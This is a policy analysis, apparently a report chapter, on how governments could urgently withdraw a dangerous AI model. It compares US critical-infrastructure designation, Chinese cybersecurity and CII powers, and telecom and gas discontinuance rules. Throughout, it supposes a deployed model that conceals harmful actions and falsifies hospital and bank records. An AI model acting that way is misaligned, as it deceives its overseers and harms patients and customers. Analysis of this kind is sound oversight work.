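Several organisations now want AI to have its own sector. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposed making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with federal security baselines and faster permits for their power supply. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) asked the president to designate the whole AI industry as a sector, including model developers and their models, data centres, chipmakers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

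Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, bases its case on CISA's four-part test for a new sector. The sector's parts must provide common functions, and disrupting them must have debilitating effects. Existing rules must fail to manage the risks across the sector, and the sector must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings. The test is somewhat demanding, since efforts to designate space systems and the bioeconomy have both been unsuccessful. But it does not cover whether the sector's products might be dangerous, or how their users would manage if the government wanted to withdraw one.

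The group is mostly worried about attacks on AI. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. A channel for sharing threat information could help other companies catch similar attacks sooner. Companies could also use it to warn each other about a misaligned model, although a developer may be less willing to report its own model's behaviour than a hacker's attack.

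For emergency withdrawal, the best argument for an AI sector is that it could help protect model weights from theft. Weights are the files that contain what a model learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model, and no government can withdraw a stolen copy on a computer it cannot find. The group cites research by the think tank RAND that identified 38 ways to attack weights. Federal help with protecting them would therefore do more to keep withdrawal possible than most of the powers in European law. CISA could give that help without a new sector, but according to CyberScoop, sector status gives companies access to a range of federal tools and services, often free, and affects how agencies use their limited resources.

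Critics object to those benefits. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, describes months of lobbying by industry groups for a status that would bring more funding and let companies and law enforcement exchange more information about Americans. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the status would largely serve to increase surveillance of the industry's critics. Their prediction is hard to test, but the concern about funding doesn't depend on it. Free federal security services are a subsidy, and the largest developers would probably have the most infrastructure for the government to protect.

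The duties in return would be light. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to develop security standards for AI. It asks Congress to let the executive branch set baselines, conceding that the president's signature would not be enough. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive critical infrastructure status eventually. But he warned against adding a sector and telling it to work like the others, because the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they work. Hayden predicted a fight over which agency would lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI policy.

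There is some evidence that even an advisory label can make it harder to shut something down. In March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states decide whom to exempt from pandemic closures. The Congressional Research Service recounts that some business leaders and federal officials then cited the guidelines as authority for keeping workplaces open against state and local orders. CISA said they were only advice, but some states had written them into their own rules, which gave them legal force there. The guidelines were meant to keep essential work going, so the case differs from that of a dangerous model. But as soon as a president declared AI critical, the model's developer could likewise cite the designation as authority to keep it running, and a state official with no technical staff might find that argument hard to answer.

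The administration has also considered creating an AI regulator, which would be quite different from a critical infrastructure sector. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the plan was modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that polices American brokers. The plan followed industry complaints about improvised government action, including the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 temporarily. President Trump had not yet reviewed it, and it was unclear what tests the regulator would run or what powers it would have. Still, a body that judges whether models are safe would be a more natural place for a withdrawal power than a council responsible for keeping infrastructure working.

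### The 48-hour case in the United States

If the evaluators took their findings to CISA on Friday morning, the agency could have the developer, both clouds and the lead agencies on a call by the afternoon, using the existing sector contacts to find the right people. If everyone agreed, the model could be off across the country that evening, sooner than under an Article 42 order and about as soon as under a British direction. But CISA could only ask them to withdraw the model. If one cloud's lawyers wanted the weekend to consider the request, banks' software would switch to that cloud and keep using the model.

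Without agreement, the government would have to work through the customers, of which federal agencies are the easiest. Under federal information security law, the homeland security secretary can issue an emergency directive to civilian agencies, and in December 2020 CISA used this power to make them disconnect compromised SolarWinds software within about a day. A similar directive could cover the model and the access keys of its agents. It would not bind the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which run their own systems.

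Next, bank regulators could send temporary orders to the largest banks on Friday night if they could show a likely threat to the bank or its depositors. A model that hides harmful actions while screening payments would probably meet that standard, but one that only drafts letters might not. Several agencies share supervision of American banks, so they would have to coordinate. Smaller banks would more likely get an urgent warning than an order.

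The government would find it harder to compel the developer. The president has emergency economic powers and export controls, but these mainly concern foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they are poorly suited to an American company serving American hospitals. Congress has created emergency powers for a particular industry before, such as the energy secretary's power to give orders to grid operators in a declared emergency. It has not done so for AI, and adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors would not create an equivalent power.

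That leaves the hospitals with the least protection, as in Europe's financial regimes. The federal health department leads their sector and could warn them within hours, but that role does not let it order them to stop using the model. The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous medical device, but software that summarises patient records probably does not count as one. State health departments license hospitals and may be able to order them to turn the model off. But all fifty departments would have to decide over a weekend, and the developer might tell each one that it was interfering with critical infrastructure.

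## China's critical information infrastructure rules and state control of cloud and AI

In China, a single agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), coordinates network security in all sectors, whereas an American official who wanted every hospital to stop using a dangerous model would have to work through dozens of separate bodies. In July 2021, the CAC had the app of Didi, a very large ride-hailing company, removed from app stores two days after announcing an investigation. China's system for designating critical infrastructure is binding, unlike the largely voluntary American one, but most of the Chinese state's powers to stop a service do not depend on designation.

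### How sector authorities identify critical systems

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and an amended version has been in force since 1 January 2026. Article 33 provides extra protection for critical information infrastructure (CII), according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article lists telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, along with any other system whose damage, failure or leaked data could severely harm national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest.

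The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the procedure for identifying CII in its 2021 CII Regulations. According to the *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, the authority for each sector writes its own identification rules. It must consider how important a system is to the sector's core work, how much harm its failure or a data leak would do, and how much this would affect other sectors. It then notifies the operator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The authority identifies systems rather than whole companies, so only some of a company's systems may be CII.

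China's critical information infrastructure (CII) regulations do not require anyone to publish the results of the designation process. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) recounts that for five years after the Cybersecurity Law was adopted, companies could not tell who would count as a CII operator. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that when the regulations came out, companies still had to wait to learn which category they fell into.

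A hospital therefore cannot look up whether its supplier is critical, just as an American hospital cannot check the secret US list. But the police ministry receives the results from every sector, including health if the health authority identifies any critical systems. The Chinese government can therefore see critical systems across the whole economy, which the EU's financial supervisors cannot. The regulations do not require the notices to record which AI models those systems use, and an official would need that information before withdrawing a model.

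### What operators must do

An operator of critical information infrastructure must set up a dedicated security body and run background checks on that body's head and other key staff. The company's top manager is responsible for security overall. The operator must back up important systems and hold emergency drills. It must also test its security at least once a year and report the results. Personal information and important data from its Chinese operations must be stored in China, unless a security assessment allows the operator to send them abroad. Network products and services that may affect national security must pass a government review before the operator can buy them.

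The backups and drills would be useful in a withdrawal, because an operator that has practised losing a system should cope better when an official switches one off. The reporting rules are less helpful, because they make no exception for deliberate shutdowns. If CII stops working or its main functions are impeded, the regulations class this as an especially grave incident, which the sector authority must report to the CAC and the police ministry. If withdrawing a model halted a hospital's patient registration, the withdrawal would be reported as such an incident.

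The fines can also discourage managers from stopping a model. When an operator neglects its duties and CII loses its main functions as a result, the company owes between 2 million and 10 million yuan (at most about $1.5 million), and each responsible manager can owe up to 1 million yuan. The law's examples of severe consequences are large data leaks and loss of function, so a model that quietly falsifies records could be covered only by the general wording. A manager who is unsure about a model therefore runs a clearer legal risk by stopping it than by leaving it on. However, the fine requires neglect, so a manager with a working backup has little to fear.

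### Control over an operator's exit

Under Article 21 of the CII Regulations, an operator that merges, splits or dissolves must promptly tell its sector authority and deal with the infrastructure as the authority requires. The article does not mention approval, which makes it looser than the telecommunications rules in some countries, where a company may not end a service until the regulator agrees. But it sets no limit on what the authority may require or how long it may take to decide, so an official could tell a dissolving company to keep a system running until someone else takes it over.

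The fine for ignoring such an instruction is at most 1 million yuan, or about $147,000. A large cloud provider could easily pay that, but it would be unlikely to defy the authority whatever the fine, because it needs permits and government customers.

Article 21 would rarely obstruct an emergency withdrawal, because it covers changes to the operator, such as mergers, splits and dissolution. Switching off one version of a model is none of these, though the list ends in "etc." and an official could interpret it more broadly. The rule is more likely to matter after a withdrawal. If a developer had to withdraw its only successful product and then collapsed, the authority could decide who received its remaining systems and whether they ran again.

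Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to all providers of network products and services, whether or not they operate CII. It forbids them to end security maintenance before the agreed or prescribed period is over, so a customer with its own copy of a withdrawn model might insist on updates until then. But it also requires providers to take remedial measures immediately when they discover a security defect or other risk, and to inform users and the authorities. This second duty is much more pressing when a model hides harmful actions, and switching the model off is an obvious way to meet it.

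### Where cloud and AI fit

Neither the law nor the regulations list cloud computing or AI as a critical sector. Cloud services fit best under "public telecommunications and information services". Potential harm to other sectors is one criterion for identifying CII, and the failure of a large cloud that hosts banks and government offices would cause such harm, so the authorities have probably identified at least parts of the biggest clouds as CII. They notify operators privately, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence either way. A cloud provider that is only a supplier to a CII operator, such as a bank, must sign a security agreement with that operator.

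Model developers are less clearly covered by the CII rules. The amended law addresses AI in Article 20, but that article is in the chapter on promoting cybersecurity. It commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, but it creates no power to stop a model. The CII rules could still apply to a developer if its model were part of a critical system, or if a CII operator wanted to buy the model and the purchase required a review.

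Under the 2020 rules for those reviews, officials considered how an interruption in supply would affect CII, including one caused by politics, diplomacy or trade. An American model that its developer or government might suddenly cut off would do badly on that test. The rules therefore steer operators towards Chinese suppliers, which the Chinese state can give orders to directly.

### Powers to stop a service

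| Power | When officials can use it | What it stops | Only for CII? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency limits on communications | Threats to national security or public order, with State Council approval | Network traffic in a region | No |
| Orders after an incident or serious risk | A cybersecurity incident, or a network with relatively significant risks | Whatever the operator must change to remove the danger | No |
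| Removal of apps | Malicious programs, banned information or, in Didi's case, illegal collection of personal information | New downloads | No |
| Suspension under the generative AI measures | Serious violations, or refusal to correct one | The provider's service | No |
| Order to stop using a product | A CII operator uses a product that lacks a required review or failed it | That operator's use | Yes |

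The emergency limits on network traffic in Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law are the most drastic and the least suitable for AI. They apply temporarily to specified regions, and cutting a province's traffic would stop payments and ambulance dispatch along with the model.

Articles 57 and 58 are more useful. After a cybersecurity incident, officials can require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to keep the harm from spreading. If a network has relatively significant risks, officials at provincial level or above can summon the person in charge, and the operator must make the changes they require. Neither article sets a notice period or requires officials to consider continuity of service. The law's definition of cybersecurity also includes the integrity of data, so it would more clearly cover an agent that falsifies records with a password the hospital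 gave it than Australia's intervention power would.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must stop generating illegal content once they find it, and retrain the model if necessary. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can suspend its service. The measures do not cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a model that only hospital clerks use may fall outside them. They also require providers to keep their services safe, stable and continuous, and a provider that did not want to switch off its service could cite this requirement.

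The law also lets officials close apps and revoke business licences, but as penalties for particular breaches, such as failing to delete banned information. Foreign companies face a different sanction. Zhang (2026) explains in a note for the Library of Congress that the authorities could previously freeze the assets of overseas parties only for activities targeting China's CII. Since January they can do so for any activity that endangers Chinese cybersecurity and has grave consequences. The amendment made designation less important, because officials no longer have to show that the target was critical.

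Only the order to stop using an unreviewed product depends on CII status, and that order is poorly suited to the 48-hour case. It would not cover a model that passed its review and later turned out to be dangerous unless officials reopened the review and failed the model.

### The Didi case

Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised more than $4 billion. The CAC had urged it to wait, according to sources cited by Reuters in *China fines Didi Global $1.2 bln for violating data security laws* (The Business Standard). On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the official notice, the review was meant to protect national data security and the public interest, and Didi would stop registering new users while it was under way.

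On 4 July the CAC told app stores to take down Didi's main app, saying it collected personal information illegally. DiDi (2021) told investors the same day that people who had already installed the app could keep using it. The ban later grew to 25 apps. Seven agencies, including the police and state security ministries, sent a joint team to the company's offices, according to Shine's *Changing gears as Didi gets nod to resume new user registration*.

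A review was supposed to take 45 days unless there were complications, but Didi's took more than a year. It ended on 21 July 2022, when the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan ($1.19 billion) for 16 illegal activities and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). Didi could register new users again from 16 January 2023, according to Reuters' *China lifts ban on ride-hailing giant Didi's new user registration* (2023). Caixin Global's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023) reported that Didi's market share had fallen from 90% to 70% by then.

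The Didi case shows that the CAC can act without a clear designation. The review rules mainly covered purchases by CII operators, and DigiChina's *Forum* calls their use against Didi "an unusual expansion". The CAC said Didi's conduct had brought serious risks to the country's CII, but would not disclose the details. It cited critical infrastructure as a reason to restrict a company, while officials in Europe and America might see it as a reason not to interfere.

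Didi is weaker evidence that China would withdraw a service people depend on. The order came within days, but it stopped Didi from growing and left existing passengers and drivers connected for the whole 18 months. The CAC may have had no need to cut them off. DW's *China fines Didi $1.2 billion* (2022) says the illegal data collection dated back to June 2015, so the timing probably had more to do with the listing than with any new danger. Still, the CAC chose a partial restriction over a complete stop, even though shutting Didi down would have stranded passengers without closing any government ministry.

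An equally partial order would do little about a misaligned AI model. If officials only removed the model's app from stores or barred new accounts, the banks and hospitals already using the model would keep using it. A model that runs on a provider's servers is easier to stop completely than an installed app because the provider can refuse every request, but someone has to order the provider to do so.

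### The AI law China does not have yet

China has no single national law on AI. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), said on 3 November 2026 that the government would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The justice minister had said in March that research on such a law would accelerate that year.

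凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) adds that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. An official who learned of a fault from the developer on the first day could save much of the 48 hours. But the plan also includes transition periods to ease the burden on companies and sandboxes for supervised experiments, so the stricter duties may take effect slowly.

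Neither report mentions a power like the European Commission's to withdraw or recall a model. Until the law exists, regulators will rely on cybersecurity, data and privacy law and on narrower rules for subjects such as AI agents and companion chatbots. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes cybersecurity, data and privacy law as the foundation of the present system. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wants a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly.

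Standards are further along, and the industry ministry has produced nearly 200 for AI. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model could pass a test for both problems and still conceal its actions, like the model in the 48-hour case.

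### Would the state use its powers?

China could probably withdraw a model faster than any country discussed so far. Its officials have broad legal grounds, and companies rarely resist them in public. Didi, for example, told investors that it would fix its problems, and when the ban ended it stressed how fully it had cooperated. The state also owns the three big telecommunications companies, all of which run clouds, and can replace their executives, so it could get them to remove a model overnight without a British-style promise of immunity.

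But the state also has a great deal invested in AI. Researchers expect 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) of new direct investment in the national computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to a planning agency spokesman cited in 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The agency's plan for the industry, reported in 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026), calls for opening up high-value uses, creating model applications for others to copy, and keeping AI under human control. An official who shut down one of those model applications to keep AI under human control would set back the plan's goal of spreading its use.

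Chinese industry is also becoming more dependent on AI. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) quotes a vice minister as saying that AI is now largely integrated into every stage of industry, from research to maintenance. Ministers have reasons to exaggerate such progress, but even if this claim is heavily exaggerated, a withdrawal would affect many factories. State ownership lets a ministry order a cloud provider to act, but the ministry may be slow to believe that the provider's AI service is dangerous if it promoted the service itself.

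How quickly a model was shut down would probably depend on whom it threatened. If it leaked state secrets or helped people organise protests, the authorities would probably switch it off within hours and accept the disruption. If it gave doctors false summaries, the evidence would have to pass through hospitals and health officials who had recommended the model, and some of them would want to be very sure before acting. The CII rules make this delay a little worse because they turn a shutdown into a grave incident for which a named manager is responsible.

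### The 48-hour case in China

Leading American developers do not sell their models in mainland China, so suppose the model is Chinese and runs on two Chinese clouds. The outside evaluators might have needed permission to find the fault. The CII Regulations forbid anyone to probe CII for weaknesses without consent from the operator, the sector authority, the CAC or the police ministry. Without such consent, evaluators could perhaps test the model through its public service, but not inside a hospital system that counts as CII. Designation could therefore delay a withdrawal by days or months, because nobody would know that one was necessary.

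If the evaluators reported their findings to the CAC on Friday morning, it could summon the developer and both cloud providers that afternoon and require them to switch the model off at the same time. A single order could cover banks, hospitals and ministries, which no financial supervisor in Europe could order. Sector authorities could tell the organisations they oversee to cancel the agents' passwords and access keys, and the CII contacts and emergency plans would help them reach the most important organisations first.

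The CAC would probably consult the health and finance authorities before giving the order, since they would have to deal with the consequences. That could take an hour or the whole weekend, and the Cybersecurity Law sets no deadline. A compromise like the one in the Didi case is quite possible, in which the CAC would block new customers on Friday but let existing hospitals keep using the model until they had a replacement. This would look decisive but leave the model running everywhere it was already doing harm.

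Open weights would also make withdrawal harder. Many leading Chinese models can be downloaded, and a hospital that runs its own copy does not need the developer or either cloud. Health officials could send an order to every hospital in the country by Saturday, but checking that each one had obeyed would take much longer.

Beijing could not withdraw copies of Chinese models held abroad. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, more than American ones, and developers have built over 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to figures that 凤凰网 cites. If one of these copies had a fault, Beijing could only warn other governments. In September, it agreed to set up a channel with Washington for communicating about AI incidents.

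## Permission to discontinue service in telecommunications and utilities

An American telephone or gas pipeline company needs a regulator's permission before it stops serving a community. This is stricter than the Chinese rule, under which an operator that dissolves only has to inform its authority and follow its instructions. The European, British and American rules described so far do not require cloud providers or AI developers to get such permission. But after deciding that a country cannot do without a service, lawmakers have often restricted its owner's freedom to stop providing it. Some scholars also want to regulate AI and cloud companies with the tools of utility law.

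### The obligation to serve

These rules grew out of the obligation to serve, a legal duty to supply all eligible customers and keep supplying them. The Nation's *Want Cheaper Flights* quotes the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, who argues that public utility law arose because certain businesses needed "the duty to provide a service once undertaken, to serve all comers" and to charge reasonable prices.

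The usual reason for requiring permission is monopoly. A second set of gas pipes under the same street costs about as much as the first but has to share its customers, so one company tends to end up supplying the whole town. A household that this company drops has no other supplier. Governments therefore often gave the company a protected territory and prices that covered its costs, and in return required it to serve remote farms as well as profitable city blocks. Without a rule on discontinuing service, the company could stop serving the farms and keep only its city customers.

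War was also a reason for the American telecommunications rule, which Congress added in 1943 when it allowed telegraph companies to merge. According to the Federal Communications Commission's order *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), one of the main worries was that mergers would cut services during the war, including those to military bases and industries.

### How an American carrier gets permission

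Section 214(a) of the Communications Act forbids a carrier to "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community without the FCC's approval. *Retiring Copper and Section 214 Discontinuances* (2021), by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, explains that the FCC must first find that "neither the present nor future public convenience and necessity will be adversely affected". If a legislature copied this rule for AI, the words "reduce, or impair" would require a developer to get permission before disabling a model's ability to act through other software, even if the model kept running.

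An ordinary application goes through these steps:

1. The carrier notifies the affected customers and tells them how to object.
2. It files an application that describes the service and the replacements that would remain.
3. Within ten business days, FCC staff either ask for missing information or publish a notice of the application.
4. Customers, state regulators and anyone else with an interest have 15 days to object.
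5. Permission follows automatically on the 31st day after the notice, unless the FCC tells the carrier otherwise. For "dominant" carriers, a class the FCC created because of their market power, the period was 60 days before the 2026 order.

When a carrier asks to discontinue service, the FCC traditionally weighs five factors: the cost to the carrier of continuing, the public's need for the service, the need for the particular facilities, whether adequate alternatives exist, and whether those alternatives cost more. None directly concerns harm that the service causes while it operates. The "public convenience and necessity" standard is broad enough for the FCC to consider such harm, but its officials have had little practice doing so.

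Applications rarely fail. Since 2013, dominant carriers have filed about 12 a year, and roughly a tenth of them drew objections. The FCC took only three off the automatic track, and it later granted all three. For most carriers, the rule adds time and paperwork but doesn't stop them from leaving. A month's wait hardly matters to a company retiring copper wires it has run for decades, but it is more than 15 times as long as the authorities have in the 48-hour case.

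### The emergency exception

A carrier that loses a service in an emergency can apply for permission to discontinue it afterwards. It must apply as soon as practicable and within 65 days. Permission takes effect from the filing date unless the FCC objects by the 15th day after filing. But the FCC's rules define an emergency discontinuance as one caused by "conditions beyond the control of such carrier", where the carrier has not restored the service or a comparable one within a reasonable time.

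Lately the main condition has been theft. Carriers filed 11 emergency applications over stolen copper cable in 2024 and 19 in 2025. AT&T applied in September 2025 after thousands of thefts and acts of vandalism in Los Angeles County, then asked for renewals in November and January because the thefts continued. In these cases the service has already failed, and the exception excuses the carrier for not restoring it. It is much less clear that a carrier could use the exception to switch off a service that works.

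The Act is more permissive than the rule. Section 214(a) lets the FCC authorise a temporary or emergency discontinuance on request, without applying the ordinary test, and does not require the cause to be beyond the carrier's control. A willing commission could therefore approve a shutdown within hours, but the carrier would have to request it, and on a weekend someone with authority to approve it would have to be available.

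### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

In March and May 2025, FCC staff waived several filing and testing requirements for carriers that wanted to retire old networks. The March 2026 order made much of this relief permanent. It let carriers "grandfather" old voice services without applying each time, so they could keep existing customers but refuse new ones. It also overrode state rules that kept old networks in service longer, and applied the 31-day period to dominant carriers as well. Part of the order took effect on 20 May, but the Federal Register's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) says that several amendments, including those to the 31-day and emergency rules, will not take effect until the FCC announces a date.

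The FCC kept its approval requirement. USTelecom, a trade association, had asked it to require only a notice from the carrier wherever customers had alternatives. The commission refused because some places still have no alternative and because unreviewed shutdowns could disrupt emergency calls, burglar alarms and medical monitoring. It still thought approval necessary even though it had set out to cut red tape and called the technology obsolete. This suggests that a similar rule for AI would probably be hard to repeal once hospitals relied on it.

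### Gas pipelines

Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act of 1938 is stricter. A gas company may not abandon any facility or service under federal jurisdiction until the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has held a hearing and approved the abandonment. The commission must find either that the gas supply is too depleted to warrant continuing, or that the public convenience or necessity permits the company to stop. The section does not provide for automatic approval or an emergency exception, although the commission has since given blanket permission for some routine cases.

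The Supreme Court has read the approval requirement strictly. In *United Gas Pipe Line Co. v. McCombs* (1979), gas producers argued that their duty to supply a pipeline had ended when their known reserves ran out. The court held that the duty continued because the commission had never approved an abandonment, so the producers still had to supply the pipeline with gas they later found under the same land.

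However, abandonment generally means a lasting end to a service. A pipeline operator that finds a leak can close the valves without a hearing, and federal safety law lets the transportation secretary order a hazardous pipeline out of use, with no prior hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. American gas law therefore allows quick safety shutdowns even though permanent withdrawal is slow. The same division would suit AI, because a developer could suspend a dangerous model immediately and decide later whether to retire it. A suspension that lasted months would be harder to distinguish from abandonment, since customers would by then have effectively lost the service.

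### Britain's telephone switch-off

No regulator had to approve the closure of Britain's old telephone network. According to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the network is privately owned and industry decided to replace it. The closure was still delayed by 13 months, mostly because of the personal alarms that many older people wear round their necks.

BT, the former state monopoly, announced in 2017 that it would move all customers to digital lines, and later set a target of the end of 2025. About 2 million people in the UK use telecare, according to the government's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025). A typical user presses a button on a pendant after a fall, and the alarm calls a response centre, usually over the old network. The consumer group Which? reported that two people died, in June and November 2023, when their telecare devices failed after the switch. The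 government then told telecoms companies to stop moving customers who had not agreed to it.

In May 2024 BT postponed its 2025 target to the end of January 2027. The head of Silver Voices, which campaigns for older people, called the new date "very premature" in the BBC's *BT scraps digital landline switch deadline*. BT replied that the old network was becoming more fragile every day. There is good evidence for that, as the network had over 2,600 major incidents in the year to March 2025, each affecting at least 500 customers. Waiting therefore also put telecare users at risk.

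The hardest task was to find the people who depended on the network. More than 600 companies sold phone services, but local councils often knew better than these companies who had an alarm. The UK government's *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026), a checklist that the industry agreed to follow, shows how much work this took. Before moving customers who have not responded, a company must:

- explain its approach to the minister or to officials
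- try to sign data-sharing agreements with every council that serves its customers, and look for other clues, such as whether a line has ever called an alarm response centre
- contact customers well in advance, where possible in at least two ways
- start with a small group of the customers least likely to come to harm

An AI developer would have a similar problem. It can see which accounts send requests to its model but may not know that one belongs to a software company whose product summarises patient records for 40 hospitals. It would have two days to find out, while the phone companies have had years.

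In early November 2026 about a million copper lines, 300,000 of them business lines, had still not moved to fibre, according to Telecompaper's *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre*. Openreach is the BT company that runs most of the UK's fixed lines. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, notes that some of the business lines serve payment terminals, alarms and lift phones, and that their owners may have forgotten about them. Households that miss the deadline will get a basic emergency line, for which Openreach will charge phone companies at least £35 a month. Business Quarter's *Openreach warns over remaining legacy connections* (2026) reported on 27 November that about 44,000 business services are incompatible with this arrangement and could be cut off.

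The comparison with AI has limits. Nobody thought the old network was doing deliberate harm, so a year's delay seemed tolerable. The checklist also lets the company reconnect the old line for a while if a customer's alarm fails after the move, but it would be a bad idea to restore a model that hides harmful actions, even briefly. Still, the case shows that withdrawal can be slow even when no law requires permission. Two deaths were enough to stop the forced moves, and ministers would face similar pressure if patients died after a hospital lost its AI system.

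### Who wants the service to stop?

The American approval rules restrain an operator that wants to stop service, but not a government that wants to make it stop. Section 214(a) begins with "No carrier shall", and it does not require an authority acting under another law to consider public convenience before ordering a shutdown.

The FCC has itself used section 214 to force carriers out. In October 2021 it revoked the authority of China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state company, on national security grounds and gave it 60 days to stop serving American customers. The FCC had spent about 18 months deciding whether the company was a threat, but the company's duty to its customers did not prevent the order.

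A binding order would probably also protect the operator. If another authority lawfully orders a carrier to switch off a service, the carrier can reasonably say that the cause is beyond its control, stop at once and file its emergency application afterwards. It would have much weaker grounds for doing this after a request, because it could have refused. In the 48-hour case, American officials would have to rely largely on requests, so a rule like section 214(a) could hinder a withdrawal that both the government and the developer wanted.

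The table assumes that a legislature had applied such a rule to AI models.

| Who decides to stop | Would the approval rule cause delay? |
|---|---|
| An authority with power to order the model off | Probably not |
| An authority that can only ask | Yes, unless the regulator quickly grants an exception |
| The developer, after finding the danger itself | Yes, unless the regulator quickly grants an exception |
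| A hospital or bank that uses the model | No, customers are free to leave |

Other laws restrain the operator more directly. For example, American officials who want a power plant's service to continue can order the plant to keep running after its owner has decided to close it.

### When the developer finds the danger

Suppose the developer in the 48-hour case discovers the concealed actions before any outside evaluator does, on Friday 8 January 2027, and wants to shut the model down. An AI model is not a telecommunications service, so section 214 does not apply and the developer can switch it off that evening. Its contracts may promise customers notice, and they may sue if they don't get it. In the EU, DORA also requires banks' contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps serving the bank. That clause was written for customers changing suppliers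 and is poorly suited to a sudden safety shutdown.

Suppose Congress had regulated designated AI developers by copying section 214(a) and the FCC's rules. The developer would file its application on Friday. If staff published the notice the same day, the developer would get permission on 8 February, or on 25 February if they took their full ten business days. If a hospital objected, the regulator might take the application off the automatic track, and then there would be no fixed date for permission.

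The developer's lawyers would look for a faster way, and they would find three that might work:

- **The emergency rule.** They could argue that a model that deceives its makers is beyond their control in the most literal sense. The regulator could answer that the service was working and that the developer chose to stop it.
- **A short suspension.** The emergency rule concerns services that the carrier does not restore within a reasonable time, which suggests that a brief interruption does not need approval. This might cover a weekend, but it probably would not cover the months that a proper investigation could take.
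- **A replacement.** Section 214(a) exempts changes in equipment or operation that do not impair the adequacy or quality of the service. Going back to the previous version might qualify if it were about as good, but in this case the previous version may have the same fault.

The developer could also stop without permission and accept the consequences. Under section 214(c), the government, a state or "any party in interest" can ask a court to halt an unauthorised discontinuance, so a hospital could seek an order to turn the model back on. A judge who had seen the evidence would probably refuse. But the developer could not be sure of that on Friday night, and employees who wanted a shutdown would first have to persuade the company's lawyers.

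These problems would be easy to fix in advance. The emergency rule already allows a carrier to apply after service has stopped. A version for AI could extend this to any developer that reasonably believes continuing would cause serious harm, and could cover partial restrictions as well as complete shutdowns. A developer might claim danger to drop unprofitable customers, but a regulator could review the evidence within a few weeks and order the service restored if the claim was false.

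### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), make the fullest case for applying utility law to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud, models and applications) and argue that a few companies dominate the first three. Narechania had earlier argued that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, the traditional reason for regulating a company as a utility.

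They propose several tools from the law of networks, platforms and utilities. Governments could bar companies from owning several layers at once, regulate their prices, and require them to treat customers equally, open their services to all and make their systems work with one another's. They also recommend public alternatives, such as a publicly owned cloud. Open access resembles the duty to accept all customers, which is half of the obligation to serve. Their main tools don't include the other half, the duty to keep providing service, or a requirement to get permission before leaving.

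Some of these tools would make an emergency withdrawal easier. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that after a failure at one cloud provider, customers could not easily restart their systems on another, because the systems are not interoperable. They also imagine a single medical model that gives plausible but wrong diagnoses across a whole health system that has few other providers to switch to. Rules that made models interchangeable would let hospitals stop using such a model within days, and a public cloud could give them an alternative, as long as it did not offer the same model.

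An open-access rule requiring developers to serve all comers would need an exception for safety. Without one, a customer whose agents are attacking other organisations could argue that the developer must keep serving it. Lawmakers could model the exception on the rules that usually let traditional utilities disconnect a customer whose equipment is dangerous.

Narechania and Sitaraman answer the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that its products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not. They add that the companies will be powerful enough to block regulation if governments wait. Their argument is persuasive for chips and clouds, where the same few companies have led for years, but weaker for models, where the market is less concentrated. If customers can already choose among several good models, monopoly is a much weaker reason to oblige any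 one developer to serve them.

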